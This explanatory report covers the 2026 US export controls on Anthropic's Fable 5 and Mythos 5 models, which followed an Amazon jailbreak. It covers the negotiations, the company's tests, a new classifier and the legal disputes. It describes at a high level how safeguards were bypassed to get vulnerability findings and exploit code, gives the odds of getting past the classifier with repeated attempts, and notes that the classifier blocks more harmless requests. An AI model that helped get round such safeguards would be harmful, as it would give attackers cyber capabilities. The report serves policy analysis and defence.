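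Export controls also cut off allies. Helen Toner, director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, told the Financial Times that the controls were "very poorly suited" to the government's aim. Toner said allied governments were supposed to be using the models for cyber defence at the time.

### What customers and allied governments knew

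Customers seem to have had almost no warning. Anthropic announced the shutdown on Friday evening and apologised for the disruption. Some parts of the US government may have kept their access. US officials and company executives told the Financial Times that the Pentagon and other agencies were still using Anthropic's "most advanced models", but the newspaper did not specify whether these included Mythos 5 or only earlier versions.

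Among the cloud companies, Amazon knew about the flaw before the government did, because its own researchers had found it. It is less clear whether Amazon knew a shutdown was coming. Herrera and Nolan quote an Amazon engineer who said some employees regretted never getting to use Fable 5, so many staff were probably as surprised as other customers.

The British government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards through UK AISI, but its first public comment suggests that the US government had not consulted it. On 13 June a spokesperson said it was "aware of reports" of the shutdown and was in contact with Anthropic and the US government "to understand the full picture", according to a Sky News report carried by Q Radio. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote on X that the main lesson was that access to AI capabilities was crucial.

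The European Commission had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models. It told the Financial Times that it was assessing what the order meant for EU citizens, and that the models were useful for cyber defence but raised serious security concerns. HEAL Security reports that the Commission also said the controls "should not be discriminatory". Nolan reported that former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said others could unplug any infrastructure they controlled.

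On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House also asked Lutnick for the order's legal basis, the technical evaluations behind it and the process officials had followed, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Rep. Sam Liccardo's office, 2026).

### Effects on users

Legion, a US company that builds software for lawyers, gave the most detailed account of harm. It sued the government on 23 June and said in its filing that it had "instantaneously" lost the latest tool central to its development work, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion called the harm "existential" and said it could not catch up in such a fast-moving market.

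That description comes from a litigant. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, and Legion could still use Anthropic's older models. Some of Legion's developers are Canadians working in Canada, who would have lost access under the order even if Anthropic had been able to block only foreign users. Its American staff lost access because Anthropic could not separate the two groups and shut the models down for everyone.

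Paying subscribers lost a promised benefit ten days before it was due to end. Anthropic had planned to include Fable 5 in premium subscriptions until 22 June and then charge for it by usage, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026). Nolan reported that Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5, but Nolan's article gives no examples of work that stopped.

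In *Thought for the week*, Hengesbaugh of the law firm Baker McKenzie suggests that companies consider building their work around more than one model to prepare for similar shutdowns, although this could be costly and inefficient. He also recommends that US companies find out which employees could keep using a model if a future order limited access to Americans.

Anthropic later warned in its prospectus for selling shares to the public that government action could lead to lost revenue, disruption and damage to its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

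## 13 June to 1 July 2026: the talks and the terms of return

Anthropic and the government spent most of the 18 days after the shutdown in talks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two letters. The first, on 26 June, allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5, and the second, on 30 June, removed the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable 5 and promised to tell the government more about its future models and about attempts to misuse them. Anthropic also published test results to support its view that the jailbreak was minor. The government does not appear to have published any, so most of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic.

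### Daily meetings and a new negotiator

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day over the first weekend, a person close to the company told Reuters. Officials told Axios that the Commerce Department expected three of them, Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini, on Monday 15 June. Anthropic also planned to meet the CIA and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to discuss how it would follow the June executive order. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes the talks up to 26 June as intense and daily.

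It is less clear who attended for the government. Anthropic lists CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director among the offices it worked with in the ten weeks before 30 June, and says CAISI researchers tested its safeguards. Neither Anthropic nor Axios names anyone from CAISI who took part.

On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, backed Anthropic in an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the restrictions.

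Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued with officials by phone on 12 June, but he stayed out of most of the talks that followed. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that this "hands-off role" helped to reduce friction. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, met Lutnick and other senior officials instead. Lutnick had addressed the June order to Amodei but addressed both release letters to Brown. Wingrove and Metz do not say which side wanted the change.

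Officials had complained about Anthropic's conduct as well as its model. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in its response to the flaw. Axios reports that Anthropic made things worse after the shutdown by publicly dismissing Amazon's findings and enlisting a security expert whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat". One source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that if nobody could make the models immune to jailbreaks, an "attitude fix" might be enough.

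Officials told Anthropic that the restrictions would end once it had addressed their security concerns, but published no standard for judging whether it had. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) credits Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent with helping calm the dispute. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reported that by September Lutnick was saying the administration trusted Anthropic because "They've done what we asked".

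### What Anthropic's tests found

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government and then gave the same tasks to less capable models.

Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. It said every model it tested could also produce the exploit demonstration, and it named eight of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models and had involved only routine defensive work.

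If the results are right, a Chinese model could already do what Amazon had demonstrated. That would weaken the case for the order, because Lutnick had cited the risk that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would use the models. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal at stake. It did not publish the number of vulnerabilities or how often each model succeeded.

The tests also covered only flaws that Amazon had already found, so they could not show what else the technique might make Fable 5 do, which was the officials' wider worry. Mayer Brown summarises press reports that the bypass gave access to "unrestricted" cyber abilities, such as finding unknown flaws and writing working exploits for them. Some outside experts told CyberScoop that the research had not shown this. The administration reportedly reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model,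 foreign adversaries could too. That is plausible, but the danger depends on what a jailbroken model can do.

UK AISI also jailbroke Fable 5, as did Amazon's researchers. Anthropic had reported in the model's technical documentation that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, multi-step tasks within days, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. On 30 June, Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

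Anthropic ranks a third, minor kind of jailbreak below narrow and universal ones. Minor jailbreaks only get answers to requests that are probably harmless but that Anthropic's classifiers block as a precaution. Anthropic calls this precaution a safety margin, and had made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It considered all the jailbreaks reported by 30 June to be minor.

### The new classifier

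Although Anthropic thought the bypass was minor, it worked with the government to train a new classifier to block it. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

The 99% figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so a different jailbreak might succeed more often. Even with that technique, if 1% of attempts succeeded and each were independent, a person who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. But repeated attempts would also give Anthropic's monitoring more chances to detect the person.

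When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. But Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, so the new classifier does little to keep those results from a user unless Opus 4.8 also refuses. It mainly addresses the government's concern that the technique could get something worse from Fable 5.

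The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic has not said how many more, so it is hard to judge whether the fix was worth the disruption to users. The company promised to keep refining the classifier.

### What CAISI tested

Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Its summary gives no scores or test methods. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, repeats the claim as CAISI's independent conclusion but cites no CAISI document.

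CAISI may not have been free to publish its own account. Days after the executive order of 2 June, administration officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75*.

If Anthropic's summary is accurate, CAISI judged the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, even though its parent, the Commerce Department, had restricted the model because someone had got past them. The two positions are compatible only if the department wanted more than very strong safeguards or was also worried about something else, such as who was using Mythos 5.

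### The letter of 26 June

Lutnick sent the first release letter on the afternoon of Friday 26 June. He wrote that work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and that "appropriate safeguards" were now in place for some trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to

- the organisations listed in an annex to the letter, and their foreign employees;
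- its own foreign employees.

Semafor put the list at more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic called them "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". About 200 firms had access to Mythos earlier that month, according to Wingrove and Metz. The letter did not cover foreign organisations, and Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated by their dependence on decisions in Washington.

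The exemption for foreign employees let a listed company give Mythos 5 to its security team without first checking each person's nationality. Lutnick could have included a similar exemption on 12 June, which might have let vetted organisations keep the model.

However, he reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements "should circumstances change" and to alter the list of organisations with access "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The remaining restrictions, including the whole licence requirement for Fable 5, would stay "in effect until further notice", according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at the government's request.

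Anthropic expected talks on Fable 5 to continue over the weekend. Axios reported on 27 June that some agencies had decided the model could safely return but that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA) still had to agree. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had said after the June order that ending the department's contract with the company was "the right move".

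More agencies seem to have been involved in lifting the controls than in imposing them. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress the original letter had needed no formal sign-off from other departments. When Lutnick announced Fable 5's return, he said his office had worked to "ensure alignment across the US Government".

### The letter of 30 June

Lutnick's second letter withdrew the licence requirement for both models. BIS had made a new evaluation of "diversion risk", the risk that an item will reach a forbidden user, according to Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The letter also listed three undertakings from Anthropic, which The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters report, quotes. The company had agreed to

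- "proactively detect and address security risks" in the models;
- work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- inform the government of "any malicious activity".

The Commerce Department could reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane says the letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The firm also says the specific terms of the commitments were still undisclosed in July. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether Anthropic was keeping them.

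The letter did not explain how the company had met the original concern about foreign users. Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide, and Anthropic announced no nationality check. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* said it was unclear what technical or policy changes had satisfied the department on this point. Officials most likely accepted stronger safeguards and more reporting instead of limits on who could use the model.

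Lutnick wrote on X that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". President Trump's June order had said that its voluntary framework did not authorise mandatory permits for new models. Spencer Fane argues that private directives backed by criminal penalties make such a framework coercive in practice.

Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on Wednesday 1 July, the date on its notice. Some websites wrongly give 18 June, perhaps because they confuse the date with the 18 days the controls lasted, but Axios reported that the model was still offline on 27 June.

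The company restored the model on its own services first, and access through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft was to follow as soon as possible. Subscribers to most paid plans could use Fable 5 for up to half of their weekly limits until 7 July and would then have to buy usage credits.

Mythos 5 returned more slowly. The second letter had removed the licence requirement, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other American and foreign partners. The government thus kept some influence over who received the model, although it no longer had the formal power to choose.

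### Anthropic's four commitments

Anthropic published four commitments on 30 June, which it described as a mix of existing work and new proposals. Its 2024 agreement with CAISI's predecessor, for example, already gave the government access to major models before release.

| Commitment | What the government receives | What Anthropic left open |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | Models that "materially advance" abilities relevant to national security, and their safeguards, for testing before broad release; help from Anthropic's staff | How long testing lasts, who decides which models qualify, and what happens if a model does badly |
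| Information about safeguards | Notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse; the new safeguards built in response; threat intelligence reports before publication | The deadline for giving notice, and what counts as "significant" |
| Joint research | Dedicated research teams, computing power and expertise in testing | How much computing power |
| A common industry standard | Evaluations, tools and best practices that officials can apply to other developers | What the standard will require, and when |

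The first two commitments provide most of the new information. Under the first, officials learn about a powerful model while its developer can still change it. The Commerce Department could use what it learns to decide whether to impose another licence requirement, although the commitment does not give officials a veto.

The second covers a gap that the Fable 5 case exposed, which is that a jailbreak that has hurt nobody will rarely meet the legal definition of an incident. When Anthropic receives a report of a serious new jailbreak, it has promised to investigate quickly, notify the appropriate officials and later let them test the fix, but it set no deadline. New York's law will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Anthropic also agreed to take part in the June order's vulnerability clearinghouse, which deals with flaws in other companies' software.

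The third and fourth commitments create no duty to report incidents. Fortune (2026) described the research teams as a way to ensure that Anthropic's models did not conflict with government priorities. Anthropic used less submissive wording, saying that the teams will work on "shared government priorities".

Anthropic's published commitments do not fully match those in Lutnick's letter. Anthropic said publicly that it would report "significant" jailbreaks and misuse patterns, but Lutnick wrote that the company would report "any malicious activity". Read literally, that could include every user who asks Fable 5 to write malware, which would overwhelm officials with trivial reports. The two sides presumably agreed on something narrower.

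The difference matters because the letter sets a penalty for breaking the undertakings. If the department decided that Anthropic had withheld something, it could restore the licence requirement, and the company might again have to switch off its models for everyone. The letter does not make clear whether breaking one of the four published promises would also justify restoring the requirement.

### A scale for judging jailbreaks

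Anthropic also proposed a way to rate jailbreaks, so that companies and governments could agree on which ones need urgent action. It was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Spencer Fane compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in software. The proposal has four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
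- **Breadth** is how many different offensive tasks the same technique works for.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack. A technique that works on the first or second try scores high.
- **Discoverability** is how easily someone can obtain the technique. One that is already available online scores high.

The first two measure what an attacker gains, and the others measure how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble. For the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promised to begin deploying temporary protections as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It was also setting up a round-the-clock team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports, and a programme through which researchers could submit jailbreaks of Fable 5.

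The scale is a proposal by companies that sell or use these models. It guides the developer's response but does not specify when a government should restrict a model.

CNAS published its own four criteria on 26 June. Universality, "unlocks" (how dangerous the resulting content is) and diffusion broadly resemble Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also during long tasks the model carries out by itself. Depth would be a useful addition to Anthropic's scale, because a model that can work for hours without supervision could do much more damage than one that answers a single question.

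CNAS also linked the government's response to the severity of the jailbreak. The mildest response would be to fix the jailbreak, and stronger ones would limit access to users with verified identities or cut off the public. CAISI and the NSA would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations and test it on other companies' models before deciding.

### Amazon's report on the scale

Anthropic had published no points or weights by 30 June, so the scores below are rough judgements based on the public evidence.

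| Criterion | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit demonstration, according to Anthropic | Low |
| Breadth | The technique found several vulnerabilities and produced one exploit; there is no public evidence that it worked for other kinds of attack | Low to moderate |
| Ease of weaponization | One expert who read the report said the researchers had asked ordinary defensive questions, which suggests that the prompts took little skill; turning minor flaws into a real attack would take more work | Moderate, but uncertain |
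| Discoverability | Amazon found the technique within days of the launch but did not publish it | Low to moderate |

The technique looks fairly minor overall, mainly because it gave users little that they could not get elsewhere. An official who believed it unlocked all of Fable 5's cyber abilities would score it high on capability gain and breadth. The scale cannot settle that disagreement without tests of how far the technique goes, but it does show which tests are needed.

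The result also depends on how the four scores are combined. Suppose each criterion runs from 1 to 5 and the technique scores 1 for capability gain, 2 for breadth, 3 for ease and 2 for discoverability. The average is 2. Now suppose a new prompt, posted online, lets anyone get the same harmless results on the first try. Ease and discoverability both rise to 5, and the average rises to 3.25, although an attacker still gains nothing new. A rule that kept the overall score low whenever capability gain was low would avoid this problem.

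The new classifier should reduce the score for ease, because the original technique now fails more than 99% of the time. It does not change the score for capability gain, which depends on what the model provides when the technique succeeds.

### Who made each decision

Anthropic designed the repair and ran the service, while the Commerce Department decided whether and when the company could offer the models to foreign users again. The table's information about testing comes from Anthropic's account of CAISI's work and, for the other agencies, from Axios' anonymous sources.

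| Decision | Government's part | Anthropic's part |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the models from 12 June | Required a licence for foreign users | Switched both models off for everyone |
| Who may use Mythos 5 from 26 June | Approved a list of organisations and kept the right to change it | Restored access for those on the list |
| How to fix the bypass | Required Anthropic to address its concerns and worked with it on the classifier | Trained the classifier and accepted more false alarms |
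| Who tests the fix | CAISI tested the old and new safeguards; the Pentagon and NSA also had to clear Fable 5 | Ran its own tests and published some of the results |
| When Fable 5 returns | Lifted the controls on 30 June | Reopened the model on 1 July and set the usage limits |
| Whether the controls come back | Decides alone, under the terms of the second letter | Can reduce the risk by keeping its undertakings |

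## June to December 2026: the legal dispute over the order and the statutes proposed

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before any court had ruled on whether he could impose them. That depends mainly on whether a company exports an AI model when a foreigner types a question into it and reads the reply. BIS, the agency that runs export controls, had told companies for years that they do not export software by letting foreigners use it on a US server. Lutnick appears to have assumed in his letter that AI models are different. A customer's lawsuit ended without a ruling, so Commerce could try the same approach on another model.

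### How an is-informed letter works

Export controls usually work through published rules that list which items need a licence and for which destinations. With an is-informed letter, BIS tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports, even if no list mentions the item. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the requirement applies immediately and that BIS avoids notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and considers objections before finalising it.

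BIS had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. In August 2022, for example, the chipmaker Nvidia told investors that it now needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips there. BIS issued public rules for the whole industry that October. Those sales were clearly exports, because a chip is a physical object that goes to an identifiable buyer.

The letters are private because BIS sends each one to a single company and has no general duty to publish it. Secrecy can protect commercial information and keep adversaries from learning which product worries officials. But BIS can choose to announce a requirement publicly in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, under the same regulation Lutnick cited, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. The case for secrecy was weak in June,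 since Anthropic announced the order the same evening.

Under that regulation, BIS reviews licence applications with a "presumption of denial". Anthropic could apply, but it was more likely to persuade officials to withdraw the requirement than to get a licence.

### The emerging-technology power

Lutnick's first legal ground was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, which covers emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. The section helps Commerce in one respect. It lists "informing a person that a license is required for export" as an example of an interim control, so Congress expected the department to use letters. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

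But the power covers only technology that the government has identified through a process described in the same section. The president leads the process, together with the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would slow its spread. The process must also include a period for public comment. The letter came only three days after the launch of Fable 5, and there is no public sign that officials took either model through these steps.

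Commerce could reply that it had started much earlier, in November 2018, when it asked for public comment on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI and machine learning. That would be a weak basis for the order, because asking the public which technologies to control is different from identifying one, and "AI" is a very broad category from which to derive a control on two named products.

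The section also requires the secretary, when setting the level of control for a technology the government has identified, to consider the likely users and which countries are already under restrictions. A requirement that applies equally to a Canadian lawyer and a Russian intelligence officer fits poorly with that duty.

The secretary also may not use this power to control anything that section 1702(b) protects, including "informational materials" such as publications and films. Harvard Law Review describes this protection, the Berman Amendment, as a limit on sanctions law that the export regulations lack, but section 4817 applies it to controls on emerging technology. If a court held that a model or its answers were informational materials, Lutnick's first ground could fail even if using the model counted as an export.

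### The military-intelligence power

The second ground, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, requires no interagency process or public comment. BIS can demand a licence for "specific exports" if it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military-intelligence use or user connected with certain countries, including Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela.

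The regulation defines a military-intelligence *use* narrowly, as work on military equipment that supports an intelligence arm of the armed forces. Stealing emails with the help of Mythos 5 might not qualify. However, BIS can also rely on the risk of a military-intelligence *user*, and its list of such users includes Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for its concern.

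The order's scope is harder to defend. Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person worldwide, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented on these grounds. Commerce's best answer is that the regulation covers *diversion*, in which a forbidden user obtains an item through someone who looks harmless. Anthropic could not reliably identify its users, so a GRU officer could have opened an account by posing as a Canadian. But the officer could just as easily have posed as an American, and the letter allowed Americans to keep using the models.

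Both grounds apply only to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Neither supports the order if using a hosted model does not count as any of these.

### Whether the models are controlled technology

In export law, "technology" means roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use something else. Rozenshtein says a model's weights fit this definition best.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put some models' weights on the control list. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025. Harvard Law Review says BIS rescinded it, whereas Mayer Brown says the administration adopted a policy of not enforcing it. In August 2026, the regulations on BIS's website still contained one of the rule's provisions, on weights produced abroad, which favours Mayer Brown's description.

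Lutnick's letter named the two models rather than their weights. Mayer Brown says Commerce had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. It also says the letter did not identify any controlled item whose development, production or use would require the models. Section 744.22 can cover items that are on no control list, so the models did not have to be listed. But Commerce still had to show that each model was an item of some kind and that foreigners were receiving it.

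Harvard Law Review suggests that the regulations might not have applied to Anthropic because they do not cover technology that is already public. The exemption includes information available to anyone by subscription, and Fable 5 had been on sale to the public for three days. But subscribers could buy only the model's answers, while its weights remained secret. The exemption also requires that people be free to pass the technology on.

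This creates a problem for Commerce too. If subscribers received the model when they used it, Anthropic had arguably made it public, but if they did not, it is unclear what the company had exported to them. The argument is weaker for Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use.

### Whether answering a prompt is a release

Under the regulations, a person releases technology by sharing it or its source code in speech or writing, or by letting a foreigner inspect an item in a way that "reveals" the technology or code. People who use Fable 5 never see its weights, design or source code. BIS also explained in 2016 that "potential access" to technology is not a release, according to Harvard Law Review.

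BIS had also addressed remote computing in three advisory opinions, which are its written answers to companies' questions. BIS (2009) considered a company that rented out computing power over the internet. The agency concluded that the service was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider sent its customers no goods, software or technology. The provider therefore did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. The June letter put Anthropic in almost the opposite position.

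BIS's *Advisory Opinions* lists the second opinion, from 11 January 2011, as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports". Burns (2013) summarises it as allowing a cloud provider to employ foreign IT staff without a licence, because the provider is not the exporter. That covers staff who might see customers' data, but it does not clearly protect an AI company whose foreign engineers work with its own secret weights. Nixon Peabody's *The export control implications of cloud computing* (2011) cautioned that the first two opinions covered few situations and left the customer responsible for compliance.

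The third, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), concerned software that foreign customers used on a US server without downloading it. BIS found that this was not an export of software, even when the customer was a foreign government. DeButts (2014) wrote that, with this opinion, BIS had fully explained how companies could offer cloud services abroad without needing export authorisation. Mayer Brown says that industry relied widely on the three opinions and that they were still on BIS's website in June 2026.

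In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to items it controls. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both infer that lawmakers thought BIS lacked this power. That inference is reasonable and also counts against Commerce, but it is not conclusive, because one chamber's vote does not change the law and Congress sometimes confirms a power an agency already has.

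### Commerce's best replies

The advisory opinions restrict Commerce less than their conclusions suggest. In 2009 BIS relied on the company's statement that customers ran their own programs and that the company could not see what they did. Anthropic, by contrast, supplies the program, and its model produces information the customer did not have before. BIS also said in 2009 that non-public technical instructions or assistance could fall under the regulations, although it was discussing help with using the service. In 2014 it found no export of software but added that "there may be export of technology in this context". A court could accept all three opinions and still find that they do not settle the matter for AI models.

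Commerce could also point to distillation, in which a developer asks one model a huge number of questions and trains another on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek copy American models' abilities this way. Commerce could argue that access to a model's answers therefore gives a determined user much of what its weights would.

Harvard Law Review replies that the possibility of distillation should not make answering a prompt a release, and it compares AI models with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into object code that it can run but people can barely read. Under the deemed-export rule, sharing source code counts as a release and sharing object code does not, even though an expert can laboriously work back from object code to source code.

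The comparison works only for foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad can still be an export. Even so, distillation is a poor justification for the June order. Distillation takes a large, organised campaign, but the order covered even a foreign student asking a single question. It also has little to do with the flaw Amazon reported, which was a way round the model's safeguards.

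Rozenshtein's argument is stronger. He suggests that the model's answers may themselves count as technology under the regulations, which cover information needed to develop or use other controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user working instructions for such a tool, the user would receive controlled information, and Commerce would not have to show that anyone had received the model.

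But this would support a much narrower order, because most answers, such as a summary of a contract, have nothing to do with controlled items. An explanation of a known software flaw would usually fall outside the regulations because the information is already public, and Anthropic described the flaws in Amazon's demonstration as known ones. Harvard Law Review also points out that Lutnick's letter did not mention answers and that future answers offer at most "potential access". Rozenshtein himself thinks Commerce could justify a complete ban on foreign access only by showing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, a point the two sides disputed.

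### Which foreigners the deemed-export rule covers

If answering a prompt is a release, the deemed-export rule applies to foreign users inside the United States. The rule treats a release to a foreign person as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Answering a Canadian engineer in Seattle would therefore be an export to Canada, and Commerce would still have to explain how that export created a risk involving Chinese or Russian military intelligence.

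The rule does not cover users outside the country, and for them Commerce's case requires an ordinary export. The strength of the case therefore depends on who the user is and what they receive.

| Person | What they receive | Best argument for control | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign employee in the US who works with the weights | The weights | This is probably a release of technology, and so a deemed export | Commerce must still show a risk of diversion |
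| Foreign user in the US | Answers | Some answers may themselves be technology | The user never sees the weights or source code |
| User abroad | Answers from a US server | The answers leave the country | The model does not, and BIS had said that using software remotely does not export it |

Commerce's strongest legal case was thus for a control on the weights, which Rozenshtein notes could have kept away researchers needed to fix the flaw. That control would not have reached ordinary users, who worried officials more.

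### Other powers the government could have used

BIS also regulates some of Americans' activities even when they export nothing. In its 2009 opinion, it warned that a cloud provider would need a licence if it knew its service would directly help certain missile, chemical or biological weapons projects. In January 2021, BIS extended these controls to cover support for foreign military intelligence services.

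These rules could have given Commerce a firmer basis, because they do not depend on the meaning of "release". They would also have better matched the danger Lutnick named. But they apply only to helping particular projects and organisations, so they would hardly have justified cutting off every foreign user.

Harvard Law Review considers a third route, the emergency sanctions law that the Treasury uses to restrict some cloud services to Russia. It finds this route even weaker because the Berman Amendment applies directly and an existing emergency order on foreign threats to US information technology covers imports. The Treasury also has no close equivalent of an is-informed letter, so it would probably have had to act more publicly.

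### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, the legal software company that lost access to Fable 5, brought the main challenge. It asked a federal court in Washington, D.C., to cancel the order and planned to ask the court to suspend it while the case continued, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic, which was still negotiating with the government, was not a party. Asked about the suit, it thanked the administration for its "ongoing partnership".

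Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency sanctions law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials.

Legion would have faced a serious obstacle in court. The 2018 act exempts export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge a federal agency's decision as arbitrary or badly explained. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a company could still argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers, but only if the violation was clear and extreme. Commerce's reading of "release" is doubtful, but a judge might not have found that it met that test. The missing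 identification process under section 4817 looks like a clearer violation, though the department could have relied on its second ground instead.

Legion dropped the case after customers regained access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge had to decide it. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm's published criticism of the government's release letters is not neutral. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off AI services "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

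An order that lasts 18 days can easily end before a court rules on it. The company with the most at stake also has good reason to negotiate rather than sue, because the officials it would sue can restore its business much sooner than a judge could.

### Questions from Congress

The House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June were Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, asked 12 questions and requested answers by 26 June. They wanted to know whether Commerce had followed the identification process in section 4817, though they cited the wrong paragraph for the comment requirement. They also asked whether

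- other public models, including ones with downloadable weights, had the same ability, and whether the department had tested them by the same standard;
- Anthropic had received the facts behind the concern and a chance to fix the problem;
- Commerce had sent similar letters to other developers, or planned to;
- a general control would go through public comment.

The answers to these questions would show whether Commerce was applying a standard or reacting to one company. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Officials considered those models less capable than Mythos but published no test results that would let outsiders check.

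At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended sending the letter without an interagency review. His defence weakens the letter's first legal ground, section 4817, which requires several departments to help identify a technology before Commerce controls it. The defence is consistent with the second ground, section 744.22(b), which does not require other departments to agree.

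S&P Global reported that members of both parties criticised BIS's approach. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies before paying for more enforcement. BIS wanted to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Kessler expected the government to write more rules on releasing frontier models but said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

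### Proposals for a clearer power

Most proposals to replace the June approach would let the government stop a dangerous model, but they differ on who should decide and what that person would have to prove.

The Remote Access Security Act, still pending at the end of June, would let BIS regulate remote access directly, which would largely settle the argument over prompts. It could also make private letters about hosted models easier to defend, but it would not address the complaint that BIS acted without published standards.

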